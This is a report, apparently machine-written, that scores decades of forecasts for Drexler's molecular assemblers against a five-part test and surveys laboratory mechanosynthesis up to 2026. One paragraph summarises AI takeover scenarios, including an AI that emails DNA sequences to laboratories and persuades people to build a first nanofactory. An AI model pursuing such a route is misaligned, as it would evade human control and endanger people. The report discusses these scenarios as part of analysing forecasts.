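# The track record of molecular assembler forecasts since Engines of Creation

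## What was forecast and how to score it

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, smaller than a living cell, that would build products by holding reactive molecules and pressing them into place one after another under programmed control. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, outlined the idea in a 1981 paper and named the machine in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers, as the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* recounts. Drexler co-founded the institute that same year to promote the subject. He expected assemblers to remake medicine, computing, spaceflight and war within the lifetimes of his readers or their families. Over the following decades, Drexler, his colleagues, transhumanists and early writers on AI risk predicted dates for the machine's arrival. Most of those dates have passed without anyone building an assembler.

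### What an assembler would do

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk, by cutting, melting and mixing. Chemists have finer control, but they still rely on molecules that tumble in a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist who wants to replace only one particular hydrogen can seldom do it by stirring in another chemical. An assembler would hold the large molecule still and bring a smaller one up against the right spot. Making or breaking bonds this way is called mechanosynthesis.

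Drexler's main evidence that such machines could work was that cells already contain something like them. The ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, which makes it a programmable builder of molecules. But it uses only one family of parts and can add them only to the end of a chain, which folds into a soft protein that cooks when heated and stops working when dry. Drexler proposed to overcome these limits with two generations of machines. Engineers would first learn to design proteins and build simple machines from them. They would then use those machines to build tougher ones that could work in acid or vacuum and attach many kinds of small molecule anywhere on a solid workpiece.

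The 1986 book described the second-generation machine as a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long (description reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). In this design, conveyors bring in molecules, some to power the motors and some as building material. A reader behind the box runs along a tape, a long polymer whose bumps code the instructions, and turns the bumps into mechanical signals. These control where the arm moves and which molecular tool is fitted to its tip. The arm presses a few atoms against the unfinished product, a chemical reaction bonds them there, and the cycle repeats.

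Drexler put the pace at a million atoms per second and thought this modest for two reasons. Fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second without any conveyor, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times faster. Heat was a concern because it makes everything jiggle at this scale. In a 1991 account that Freitas and Merkle also quote, Drexler proposed making the arm thick and therefore stiff, which he thought could hold errors to one in a trillion.

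Drexler wrote in *Engines* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist," though critics often took him to promise a machine that could make anything. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in the book only in a section heading. A fair test should therefore require a wide range of products, but not every possible one.

### Why copying mattered

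A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large enough for a person to hold. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. In 1986, Drexler proposed solving this problem by having the assembler build more assemblers.

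Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying system, with several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a small computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the system copies itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy also copies itself, so the population after *n* such periods is 2ⁿ. After ten hours, or 36 periods, there are 2³⁶ systems, about 68.7 billion. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the total mass reaches a tonne after some 65 doublings, or about 18 hours, which fits Drexler's "less than a day."

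Self-replicating assemblers would need feedstock, energy and instructions, as Drexler noted, and they would stop multiplying when the chemicals ran out. Even so, the speed at which they could multiply explains why many forecasters hardly distinguish the date of the first working assembler from the date when assemblers change the world, which would otherwise look careless. If the number of assemblers doubles every 15 minutes, the two dates nearly coincide.

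### From assembler to nanofactory

Six years later Drexler changed the design. *Nanosystems* (1992) mainly describes a factory whose machines are fixed in place. Small organic molecules enter in solution. Sorting devices pick them out and orient them, and mills, which repeat one operation at high speed, join them into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms then join the blocks into larger ones, and so on through ten stages of progressively bigger and slower machinery. Drexler called this convergent assembly. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the system would weigh about a kilogram and make a one-kilogram product in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also produce a second factory in about an hour.

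Drexler later explained the change on engineering grounds, writing in the letter that opens the 2006 edition that further study had shown tiny self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. The nanofactory it describes would weigh ten kilograms and make ten kilograms of goods "in hours or less." The Foresight Institute's history adds a second problem with the earlier idea. *Engines* had warned that runaway replicators might destroy the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo," and scientists did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible.

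The break with 1986 was less complete than either account suggests. *Nanosystems* also describes a small enclosed assembler with a pair of manipulators. Freitas and Merkle report that it would produce so much waste that it would need a pump to expel it. *Nanosystems* also retains fast growth, listing production systems that can double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, less than three hours.

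The terminology also changed, from molecular nanotechnology to molecular manufacturing and finally to atomically precise manufacturing, which means making products in which the position of every atom is specified. The charity evaluator GiveWell complained in its 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that the concept "lacks a precise definition," so its reviewers could not tell how far the experts they interviewed disagreed about timing. Older forecasts have the same problem. Writers in 1990 and 2010 may have been predicting dates for different machines, and a usable test has to cover both.

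Some arguments that an AI could seize control from humanity depend on molecular assemblers arriving very fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that gets from solving protein folding to working nanotechnology in about a week. In his later essay *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins into a first-stage nanofactory. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI would have to run physical experiments but predicts that they would delay a superintelligence very little. Other scenarios are less abrupt. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, place atomically precise manufacturing last, after a phase of AI-directed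 human labour and a phase of autonomous replicators. Since the 1980s, people who knew the designs well have forecast when this technology would arrive, and the accuracy of their forecasts is some evidence of how far a persuasive design is from a working machine.

### A test for arrival

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends that anyone estimating how quickly AI could deliver a technology first pick one and define it concretely. The same advice applies to scoring old forecasts. The Foresight Institute set a precedent in 1996 with its Feynman Grand Prize, which offers $250,000 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and a working nanoscale computing device with specified features. But these are components, and the forecasts were about a manufacturing system. The resolution criterion for such a system (the test that decides whether a forecast came true) needs five parts.

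1. Programmable positioning. The machine puts reactive molecules where its instructions direct, to about a tenth of a nanometre, and new instructions give a new product without new hardware. Molecules that find their own places by drifting and sticking, as in DNA origami, do not count.
2. Covalent three-dimensional products. Strong chemical bonds hold the product together in every direction. The letters "IBM" that researchers once spelled out in single atoms on a flat surface fail this part. So does a protein, whose chain is covalent but whose folded shape depends on much weaker forces.
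3. A wide range of products. One machine can make many different structures, including some that its builders had not thought of when they built it.
4. The ability to make its own parts. The system can produce every component of another system like it. People or other machines may supply the feedstock and put the parts together, so a nanofactory passes without being a free-living replicator.
5. Useful output. The product leaves the laboratory and does a job. A gram a day is an undemanding threshold beside the kilogram an hour in *Nanosystems*. The figure is arbitrary, but no verdict at the end of 2026 turns on it.

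Living cells are evidence about whether molecular assemblers are feasible, but they don't count as fulfilling a forecast. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents algae as proof that self-copying, solar-powered micro-factories already exist. These already existed in 1986, so nobody was forecasting them. Drexler's definition of molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems*, as quoted in a Slashdot review, also requires "nonbiological molecular machinery."

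Strict scoring requires all five parts in one system. Lenient scoring requires only the first two, at laboratory scale, even if the work is slow and yields few products.

An invented case shows the difference. Suppose an engineer writes in 2000, "The first working assembler will be running by 2020." In 2019 a laboratory demonstrates a computer-controlled probe that sets reactive molecules on a crystal one at a time and, after a week, has built a covalent block of forty atoms. A lenient judge scores a hit, because the machine assembled molecules under program control and the engineer promised nothing else. A strict judge scores a miss, because the probe makes only one sort of block, none of its own parts and nothing useful. Both judges have the facts right, but we can usually choose between their verdicts by reading the rest of the engineer's page. If it goes on to describe cheap solar panels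 and machines that repair cells, the engineer meant a device that could make them, and the strict verdict is the fair one. Most writers on assemblers described similar uses, so this report gives the strict verdict first and adds the lenient one wherever the two differ.

### Kinds of forecast

The statements in the record differ in how much they commit their authors to.

| Kind of statement | Typical wording | What counts as a miss |
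|---|---|---|
| Point date | "by 2015" | The year ends and no system passes the test |
| Range | "in ten to fifty years" | The far end of the range passes and no system passes the test |
| Mild expectation | "would not be surprising" | Nothing; the statement is unscorable |
| Planning assumption | "let us plan for 2015" | The plan misses its own milestones; the author has missed a forecast only if they also said they expected the date |
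| Conditional forecast | "within a decade, given the money" | The condition holds, the time runs out and no system passes the test |

A point date is the easiest forecast to score, unless it comes with a probability. Someone who gave even odds of an assembler by 2015 was not wrong merely because none was built by then. If ten people give even odds on separate questions, about five should turn out right, and ten misses would be strong evidence against the forecasts. Ten people giving even odds on the same machine tell us much less, because they will all be right or all be wrong together.

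The wider a forecast's range, the harder it is to prove wrong. *Engines* put the arrival of these developments "within ten to fifty years," which from 1986 means 1996 to 2036, so the forecast is still open. But each year without them weakens it. A reader who spread their expectation evenly across the range would have put a 75% chance on arrival by the end of 2026. The 2006 edition repeats the sentence, but the range should still be counted from 1986, because otherwise each reprint could extend the deadline.

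Mild expectations cause the most trouble, because readers remember them as predictions of a date. Drexler used the words "would not be surprising" before the US Senate in 1992. That phrase means only that the event's probability is not tiny, so no single outcome can contradict it. The 2006 letter is even vaguer. It gives no year for abilities that "may arrive sooner than most would expect," and nobody had measured what most people expected. Such phrases are useful evidence of an author's mood, but they should not be counted as hits or misses.

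Planning assumptions look like point dates, but an organisation that prepares for assemblers to arrive in 2015 may think they are unlikely by then and still want to be ready, as a city plans for a flood it does not expect that year.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition was met. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell in 2015 that, with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, a form of atomically precise manufacturing able to change society might be possible within a decade. That decade ended in 2025. GiveWell found no focused research effort towards the goal when it looked, and unless one began soon afterwards, the forecast is void rather than wrong. "Substantial" is also too vague to test without a figure, because a defender can blame any failure on too little money. A conditional forecast should count as testable only if its author said roughly how much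 money, or what sort of programme, would satisfy the condition.

### Open dates and surviving quotations

A forecast for 2040 cannot be scored in 2026. Counting it as a miss would assume that it will fail, and the lack of a refutation so far does not make it a success. But excluding such forecasts skews the sample by leaving out people who named distant years. Since no system passes the strict test today, every forecast of arrival whose date has passed is a miss, and the success rate has to be zero. It is more informative to look at how many separate people gave dates, how firmly they gave them, and how long ago the dates passed. Some sceptical forecasts can already be scored as correct, such as a 1990 forecast that there would be no assemblers by 2020.

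The sample is also biased toward forecasts that name a year, and this bias is harder to correct. Newsletters, talks and other people's books repeat dated forecasts but not statements like "I have no idea." According to the Foresight Institute's history, powerful technologies will in time reach the limits set by physical law, but nobody can confidently predict "how, when, and at what cost." Few people will quote that as a failed forecast, though it may be closer than the famous dates to what many in the field believed. People also tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it, so "within a decade, given substantial investment" becomes "within a decade."

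Scoring is fairer when it uses the original wording, including any conditions, wherever that survives. It should also count a date that one author repeats in five talks as a single forecast, and treat forecasters who read each other's work and met at the same conferences as less than fully independent. A missed forecast still counts as a miss, but a large number of failed dates probably overstates how confident the whole community was.

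## What laboratories can build at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no device passes the five-part test. The closest is a microscope in Ottawa that places carbon atoms on a silicon crystal, one pair at a time, at spots its operators choose. It works at about four degrees above absolute zero, and its largest carbon pattern contains 18 atoms. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura 2026), an admiring survey for the book's anniversary, calls the nanofactory "a long-term goal."

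Other laboratories beat the Ottawa microscope on some parts of the test. Some pattern thousands of sites in a day, some join a greater variety of building blocks, and one company makes chips that already do a job. But they do these things on separate machines, so their combined results do not pass the test.

### Moving and removing atoms

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so the needle can map single atoms. It can also push them around. In 1989 IBM researchers used such a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on a chilled nickel crystal, which held the xenon only by weak forces. The job took many hours, if not days, according to MIT's *Researchers “reprogram” materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*.

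Software can now do this kind of work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper, assigns each one to a target site, and learns from earlier attempts how to drag them there. The system built a lattice that imitates the electronic behaviour of graphene. Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that an AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory moved molecules one by one for more than 25 hours.

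Some headlines have overstated the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes the Oak Ridge system, which moves whole molecules. Dexter (2026), in *Будущее уже наступило?* ("Has the future already arrived?"), reports a "nanofabricator" for AI, but the autonomous "materials factories" it mentions are still only planned.

Hydrogen lithography works with stronger bonds. The operator starts with a silicon crystal covered in hydrogen and uses electrons from the needle to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. The bare spots are reactive, so a gas let in afterwards sticks only there. Joseph Lyding first demonstrated the method about thirty years ago. Lyding (2025), in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, called it the only fabrication tool with atomic resolution for silicon surfaces, but the Ottawa work has since made that description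 outdated.

Zyvex Labs, a Texas company whose founder set out to develop atomically precise manufacturing, sells a hydrogen lithography machine called ZyvexLitho1. The machine uses the silicon lattice as a coordinate grid and removes the hydrogen atoms at specified positions. The company's John Randall told Dallas Innovates that the system would not be aimed at manufacturing.

Silicon Quantum Computing, in Sydney, has taken the method furthest. Buntz (2026), in *Quantum computing advance*, reports that the company patterned roughly 15,000 quantum dots (tiny islands that trap electrons) in a 100 by 150 grid. The precision of 0.13 nanometres, reported in Quantum Computing Report's *SQC Launches Quantum Twins Simulator and Reports 15,000 Qubit Register Fabrication*, is close to what the test requires. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Silicon Quantum Computing Launches Quantum Twins Simulator, Showcasing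 15,000 Qubit Registers* reports that in November 2025 the company patterned 250,000 qubit registers, the sites that would hold quantum information, within eight hours. That is about nine registers a second, whereas Drexler's assembler was supposed to place a million atoms a second.

Hydrogen lithography is weakest in its second step, when new atoms arrive. The machine controls where the gaps go, but the gas molecules land in random orientations. SciTechDaily reports that single atoms of phosphorus, the usual choice for quantum chips, end up in the right place only 70% of the time. So despite its speed and precision, the method does not pass the first part of the test on its own.

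A team from MIT, Oak Ridge and other institutions has moved far more atoms, using an electron beam instead of a needle. According to MIT, the beam pushed whole columns of chromium atoms to new positions inside a crystal about 13 nanometres thick, making more than 40,000 defects in about 40 minutes at room temperature. The defects survive in air because they lie below the surface. But the beam only rearranges an existing crystal. The crystal's unusual electronic structure probably helped, and the team is still finding out which other materials would work.

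### Making bonds by position

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that the Canadian government partly funds, has come closest to the mechanosynthesis that Drexler proposed. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle are co-authors of its papers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the company's experiments to more than two decades of theoretical work on mechanosynthetic tools and reactions.

The needle of an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope is a poor chemical tool because the arrangement of atoms at its end is uncertain and can change when it touches the surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping the roles of needle and surface. They scattered tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon and lowered a silicon pyramid towards them. The top of the pyramid is a clean,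 flat crystal face tens of nanometres across. Each upright molecule acts as a needle, producing an image of that face, and can then react with it.

The molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, three legs that grip the silicon, and a head made of two carbon atoms under an iodine cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it to put the two carbon atoms on the pyramid, in these steps:

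1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the pyramid's top, which leaves a pair of reactive sites.
2. A higher voltage strips the iodine cap from the molecule and exposes a reactive carbon atom.
3. The microscope lines the molecule up with the two sites and sets the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical motion drives what follows.
4. The pyramid approaches, retracts and takes an image. It then goes 50 picometres deeper and repeats the cycle until the image changes. Fifty picometres is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
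5. When the carbon gets close enough it bonds to a silicon atom. As the pyramid pulls away, the link between carbon and germanium usually breaks first, and the carbon pair stays behind and folds over to bond to the second site.

Each transfer of a carbon pair uses up one molecule, so the microscope moves to a fresh one for the next pair. The team drew an X of 18 carbon atoms with nine transfers. It also put one carbon pair on top of another to make a four-carbon chain, a structure nobody had reported before.

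In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, which has no hydrogen to protect it. The molecule left carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which limited the team to about five operations in a row. A redesigned molecule, with shorter legs and carbon in place of the germanium, removed a silicon atom every time, and the team used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

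| Operation | Successes | Temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 4.4 K | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared sites | 184 of 197 | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
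| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 4 K | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 4 K and 77 K | Blue and colleagues |

These are good rates for single reactions, but errors compound over a sequence. Cowie and colleagues chained four steps to produce a pattern of eight carbon atoms, and multiplying the steps' success rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing it without a mistake. At the 93% rate for a first carbon pair, a hundred placements in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Drexler's 1991 design aimed for one error in a trillion. None of the 163 silicon removals failed, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of one or two per cent.

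Repair would help, and Blue and colleagues have a first example. One of their operations removed a silicon atom and left a second one loose on the surface, and they picked up the loose atom with another molecule.

The positioning requirement therefore counts as met at laboratory scale. The microscope aligns reactive molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre, and the same hardware can make a new pattern from a new list of sites. The second part of the test, a covalent product in three dimensions, is harder to judge. All the bonds are covalent, but the nine carbon pairs in the X are attached only to the silicon underneath, not to each other. The four-carbon chains are the only structures the microscope has built upwards, and they go up by one step.

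Anyone who accepts those chains as three-dimensional could say the lenient test was passed in May 2026. An earlier date is hard to justify because, as Cowie and colleagues recount, older work with scanning probes had joined molecules into larger carbon structures, but these spread along the surface. Any forecast of an assembler by a date before 2026 therefore fails both the lenient and the strict test.

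### Machines that make many products

CBN has used its microscope to add one kind of fragment to one kind of crystal. Chemists have made a wider range of products with molecular machines that work in solution, as the ribosome does.

David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester demonstrated the best-known one in 2013. A ring-shaped molecule moves along a molecular track that carries amino acids, removing each one it reaches and adding it to a growing chain. The machine is about a tenth as long as a ribosome, according to the Foresight Institute's *Artificial molecular machine synthesizes a small peptide*. In *Efficient Assembly of Threaded Molecular Machines for Sequence Specific Synthesis*, a version with four loading sites added all four amino acids in the intended order. The chemists isolated the product in 53% yield and detected no chains with a wrong or missing unit.

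These first machines could make only the type of bond that holds proteins together. *A track-based molecular synthesizer that builds a single-sequence oligomer* reports a machine that joins its building blocks through carbon–carbon bonds, which could lead to tougher materials. In all of these machines, the order of the blocks on the track determines the product, so a chemist who wants a different chain has to make a different track.

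A DNA machine comes closer to real programming. It has two pieces, one carrying the chemistry and the other the instructions, as Chemistry World's *DNA machine can be programmed to produce a wide range of polymers* explains. When the pieces meet, they assemble themselves and build the chain the instructions specify from natural or synthetic blocks. Other researchers are still working on the basic parts for longer syntheses. *A palindromic triplex architecture for DNA-templated synthesis* (2026) presents a template meant as the core of an artificial ribosome and tests it on single-step reactions.

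DNA can also be the building material. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, hundreds of short strands fold a long strand into a chosen shape by pinning distant parts of it together. A designer can get almost any outline by ordering different short strands. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter on molecular nanotechnology, lists new design rules for faster folding with higher yields, and a computational framework for structures on the scale of a thousandth of a millimetre. It also mentions reconfigurable arrays of DNA-origami robots from November 2025.

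Designed proteins can take similarly varied shapes, and they can bind chosen targets or speed up reactions. But both technologies rely on self-assembly and weak forces, so neither passes the first two parts of the test. The DNA machine partly meets the third part, a wide range of products. It makes many different products from one set of equipment, but all of them are chains.

### Self-made parts and useful products

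Nothing in these laboratories comes close to making its own parts. CBN's chemists synthesise the tool molecules in ordinary glassware. Its technicians etch each pyramid, about a fifth of a millimetre tall, in a hot potassium hydroxide bath and heat it to 1,200 °C. The microscope is custom-built and sits in liquid helium. The tool molecule, the smallest of these components, has about fifty atoms of five elements, and the microscope has so far added atoms of only one of those elements.

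The long-term goal of Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration is a working factory that builds with diamond-like materials. The first known attempt to describe a full development path to such a factory appeared in 2025, but nobody has built one.

Laboratories can already pattern a useful product at atomic precision, but not in the quantity the test requires. Silicon Quantum Computing has launched its 15,000-dot arrays as a simulator for designing molecules and materials, and they have already reproduced a material's change from metal to insulator. The test's threshold of a gram of carbon a day means adding about 6 × 10¹⁷ atoms every second, and no machine that positions atoms one at a time is remotely close.

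Atomic Machines' Matter Compiler makes micro-machines, which have parts thousands of atoms across. Its name, and the company's advertising of it as a factory that turns digital designs into working devices, can make it sound like Drexler's idea.

### Steps that did arrive

People who forecast assemblers in the 1980s and 1990s expected other advances to come first, and several have. Designed proteins are the clearest case. Drexler's 1981 paper proposed protein design as the way to start building molecular machinery, before anyone could design a protein. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and their colleagues made Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature. AI systems now design proteins too, and companies are being founded on the results. One of them, Skape Bio, is commercialising small designed proteins that act on a large family of cell receptors, Brevix reports.

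No one has carried out the second stage of Drexler's plan, in which protein machines build tougher machines. CBN skips proteins and works directly with hard materials, using a large microscope.

Researchers positioned individual atoms within three years of the publication of *Engines of Creation*. Large DNA structures took longer. Nadrian Seeman proposed building lattices from DNA in 1982, and DNA origami made complicated shapes routine after 2006. Mechanosynthesis took the longest. *Nanosystems* set out the theory in 1992, and laboratories achieved controlled assembly of carbon structures in 2026.

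A forecaster who gave a date for one of these steps deserves credit if it was achieved by then. That does not make a forecast of the assembler correct, because each step leaves the next one to be done. Ventura distinguishes molecular machines, assemblers, manufacturing systems and self-replicating systems, and points out that having one does not automatically bring any of the others.

The table gives the best result for each part of the test. They come from different machines, and no single device meets all five.

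| Part of the test | Best demonstration by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable positioning | Cowie and colleagues put carbon pairs on chosen silicon sites, with 93% success for a first pair, at 4 K | Met at laboratory scale |
| Covalent three-dimensional products | Cowie and colleagues made an 18-atom carbon pattern on silicon and, separately, four-carbon chains one step high | Partly met |
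| A wide range of products | A DNA machine joins many kinds of building block to order, but only into chains (Chemistry World) | Partly met |
| The ability to make its own parts | None | Not met |
| Useful output | Silicon Quantum Computing's 15,000-dot arrays work as a simulator (Quantum Computing Report); output is far below a gram a day | Partly met |

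## Drexler's own dates

Drexler thought nobody could predict when the assembler would arrive and explained why, but he gave dates when pressed. Nearly all of them derive from either a range of ten to fifty years from 1986 or an estimate of about fifteen years from the early 1990s. The fifteen-year estimate was wrong, and the range runs until 2036.

Drexler explained his caution in a chapter on prediction in *Engines Of Creation*. Engineers "cannot accurately predict when a technology will be developed," he wrote, because development always involves uncertainties. His example was the space shuttle, which was clearly possible, though forecasts missed its first launch by years and its cost by billions of dollars. He compared technology to a race in which natural law fixes the finishing line but nobody can predict the runners' route or pace. The physicist Richard Feynman saw in 1959 that tiny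 machines could direct chemical synthesis, but he could not have said when they would. Biochemists then learned to make DNA to order using chemical tricks instead of such machines.

The same chapter discusses Leonardo da Vinci, who proposed ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone used them. Drexler found this encouraging because Leonardo's design was sound and only the parts were missing. The long delay is less encouraging about dates, but Drexler argued that Leonardo's successors had to learn to make hard, accurate metal, whereas atoms "come prefabricated and perfectly standardized" and builders need only assemble them. Assembling them has turned out to be the hard part, as the Ottawa team's failures on bare silicon show.

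### The dates in *Engines*

Drexler's best-known forecast is that "these developments will sweep the world within ten to fifty years," within the expected lifetimes of his readers or their families. He was answering readers who might accept that assemblers are feasible but ask why we shouldn't wait and see. He wanted to show that the subject mattered to people then alive, and a wide range was enough for that. The forecast is for the spread of the technology, not the first working machine, although the gap would be short if assemblers copied themselves in minutes.

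Readers have remembered the forecast differently. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the book for *Technology Review*, gave Drexler's estimate as "under fifty years" and said he agreed. This matches the upper end of Drexler's range of ten to fifty years but omits the lower end. The writer Peter McCluskey has described the book as forecasting assemblers in 30 years, but it contains no such forecast. He may have had in mind the midpoint of the range or a passage about medicine that mentions thirty years. The *New York Times* reviewer expected a long wait, arguing that evolution took about two billion years to get from proteins to a nerve cell. The wait has been long, but the argument was weak, since engineers don't work by blind trial and error.

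The later chapters give more dates, mostly for medical advances. These forecasts depend on cell repair machines, which would be about the size of bacteria and viruses and would enter a cell to mend it molecule by molecule.

| Development | Drexler's wording in 1986 | Years covered | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology sweeps the world | "within ten to fifty years" | 1996–2036 | Open |
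| Conventional research lengthens lives substantially | "may", over "the next ten to twenty years" | Up to 2006 | Unscorable; a miss if read as a firm forecast |
| Early cell repair machines | "likely", "within several decades" | No fixed end | Open |
| Doctors can revive patients preserved after death | "three to ten decades", "at a guess" | 2016–2086 | Open |
| Assemblers, cheap spaceflight and cell repair | In the next century | Up to 2086, or 2100 | Open |

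The entry for the next century is much less precise than the ten to fifty years in the opening chapter. Drexler may have been writing loosely, but anyone who quotes the book for a single date has to ignore one of the two passages.

Drexler was more confident about the order of events than about their dates. He wrote that assemblers would "surely arrive before the complete automation of industry," and neither has happened yet. He also quoted a NASA scientist who told CBS radio in 1981 that engineers would be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years, a period that ended in 2001. Drexler agreed that such robots were possible and that only the timing was in doubt.

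Drexler's forecast of rapid progress on cell repair machines depends on an assumption about computers. He conceded that the state of biochemistry might suggest centuries of work just to collect the basic knowledge. A committed pessimist, he wrote, might say that people would need a million years to develop advanced repair machines. But he expected AI systems to do engineering a million times faster than people, which would reduce a million years of work to one. This argument answers any estimate of the difficulty, however large, provided that the AI arrives and experiments can keep up with it, but it gives no date for the AI or for the assemblers that would build the AI's instruments.

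The passage most often held against Drexler concerns someone who was 30 when the book appeared. Statistical tables that assumed no medical progress gave this person almost fifty more years, well into the 2030s. Drexler thought fairly routine advances would probably add "years, perhaps decades" to that lifespan by 2030. He wrote that "the medicine of 2010, 2020, and 2030" seemed likely to carry the person into the 2040s and 2050s, by which time actual rejuvenation might be possible.

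Drexler forecast only enough ordinary progress by 2010 or 2020 to keep a person alive until cell repair machines came. He did not forecast cell repair itself for those dates, though critics have read his forecast as a promise that people born in the 1950s would be growing younger by now. The thirty-year-old is now 70. Reaching 2040 means living to 84, about four years beyond what the tables gave, so the low end of the forecast is modest and could easily come true. The high end, with decades added by 2030, has four years left and looks very unlikely. Drexler wrote only that rejuvenation "may" happen, and nobody can judge that claim before the 2040s.

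In the same passage, Drexler warned readers that dates "must remain mere guesses," but wrote that a guess was more useful than a question mark. That is reasonable, although people tend to repeat a guess from a popular book without saying it was a guess.

### Fifteen years

Drexler's next book for general readers, *Unbounding the Future* (1991), written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, was even more guarded. Its chapter on timing, which appears online as the Foresight Institute's *Paths Pioneers and Progress*, opens by saying that no one knows when nanotechnology will be achieved. Drexler and his co-authors thought that timetables could "only be guessed at."

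On 26 June 1992, Drexler testified to the Senate subcommittee on science, technology and space. Its chairman, Al Gore, asked him what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of federal and private support that biotechnology had received over the previous ten years.

Drexler said the question of timing was one of the hardest to answer in the field. He could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but he did not know how to calculate the progress of a research programme that had to overcome a series of challenges. He then gave his usual reply, that fifteen years (2007, counting from the hearing) "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

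It isn't clear whether Gore's condition applies to that answer. The question was about a well-funded field, which suggests that the answer assumed good funding. But Drexler introduced the figure as what he "commonly" said, and most people who asked him presumably didn't specify a budget. If the condition applies, the forecast probably can't be scored, since GiveWell could find no focused research effort even in 2015. If it doesn't, the answer is still only a mild expectation.

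Both qualifications soon got lost. In *It's a Small, Small World*, Reason magazine's account of the hearing, Gore simply asks when it will happen. The article quotes Drexler correctly, then sums up his words as an end to physical labour, disease, ageing and poverty, "and all of it would happen in 15 years!"

Drexler explained where the number came from in an interview the same year with Mary Eisenhart (1992), published as *Nanotechnology Separating Myth From Reality*. He started from the atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a fine tip. He compared it to a robot arm that ends in a rough rock, and he wanted to add an antibody fragment as a hand to grip a chosen molecule.

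1. A laboratory builds a crude version of this manipulator. Several researchers had told him it would take a few months.
2. Over about five years, engineers turn it into a capable system and learn to build with it. They can then make machines with about a hundred moving parts.
3. A machine that complex is itself able to build things, following instructions broadcast to it as sound. In a "multi-year" effort, machines of this kind, about a tenth of a thousandth of a millimetre across, make more of themselves and then products in visible quantities.
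4. Another five years, with large sums coming in by the end, lead to advanced molecular manufacturing of a very wide range of materials and structures.

Drexler said the steps added up to fifteen years, but he told Eisenhart that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number." The figures he gave come to a little over ten, so he must have allowed about five for the third step.

This is the most informative of his forecasts because it has milestones. The hundred-part machines were due in about 1997, but at the end of 2026 the Ottawa microscope's 18-atom pattern has no moving parts. The plan stalled at its second step, which is almost thirty years overdue. Drexler had assumed that an experiment would take about a day, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and that each stage would produce something useful enough to fund the next. Five years per stage looks reasonable under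 those assumptions, but he had no completed stage from which to estimate the others.

The fifteen-year figure was also more optimistic than the book. It pointed to 2007, nine years before the 2016 midpoint of the 1986 range. Drexler told Eisenhart that laboratories had become better at making molecules and at moving objects with subatomic precision, and that he had begun to study the first steps. His earlier work had dealt with long-term capabilities, which he thought were in many ways simpler to analyse, just as digital logic is simpler than the messy electronics underneath it. This should probably have made him more pessimistic, because he had spent years on the easier part of the problem and had only recently turned to the part that would decide the date.

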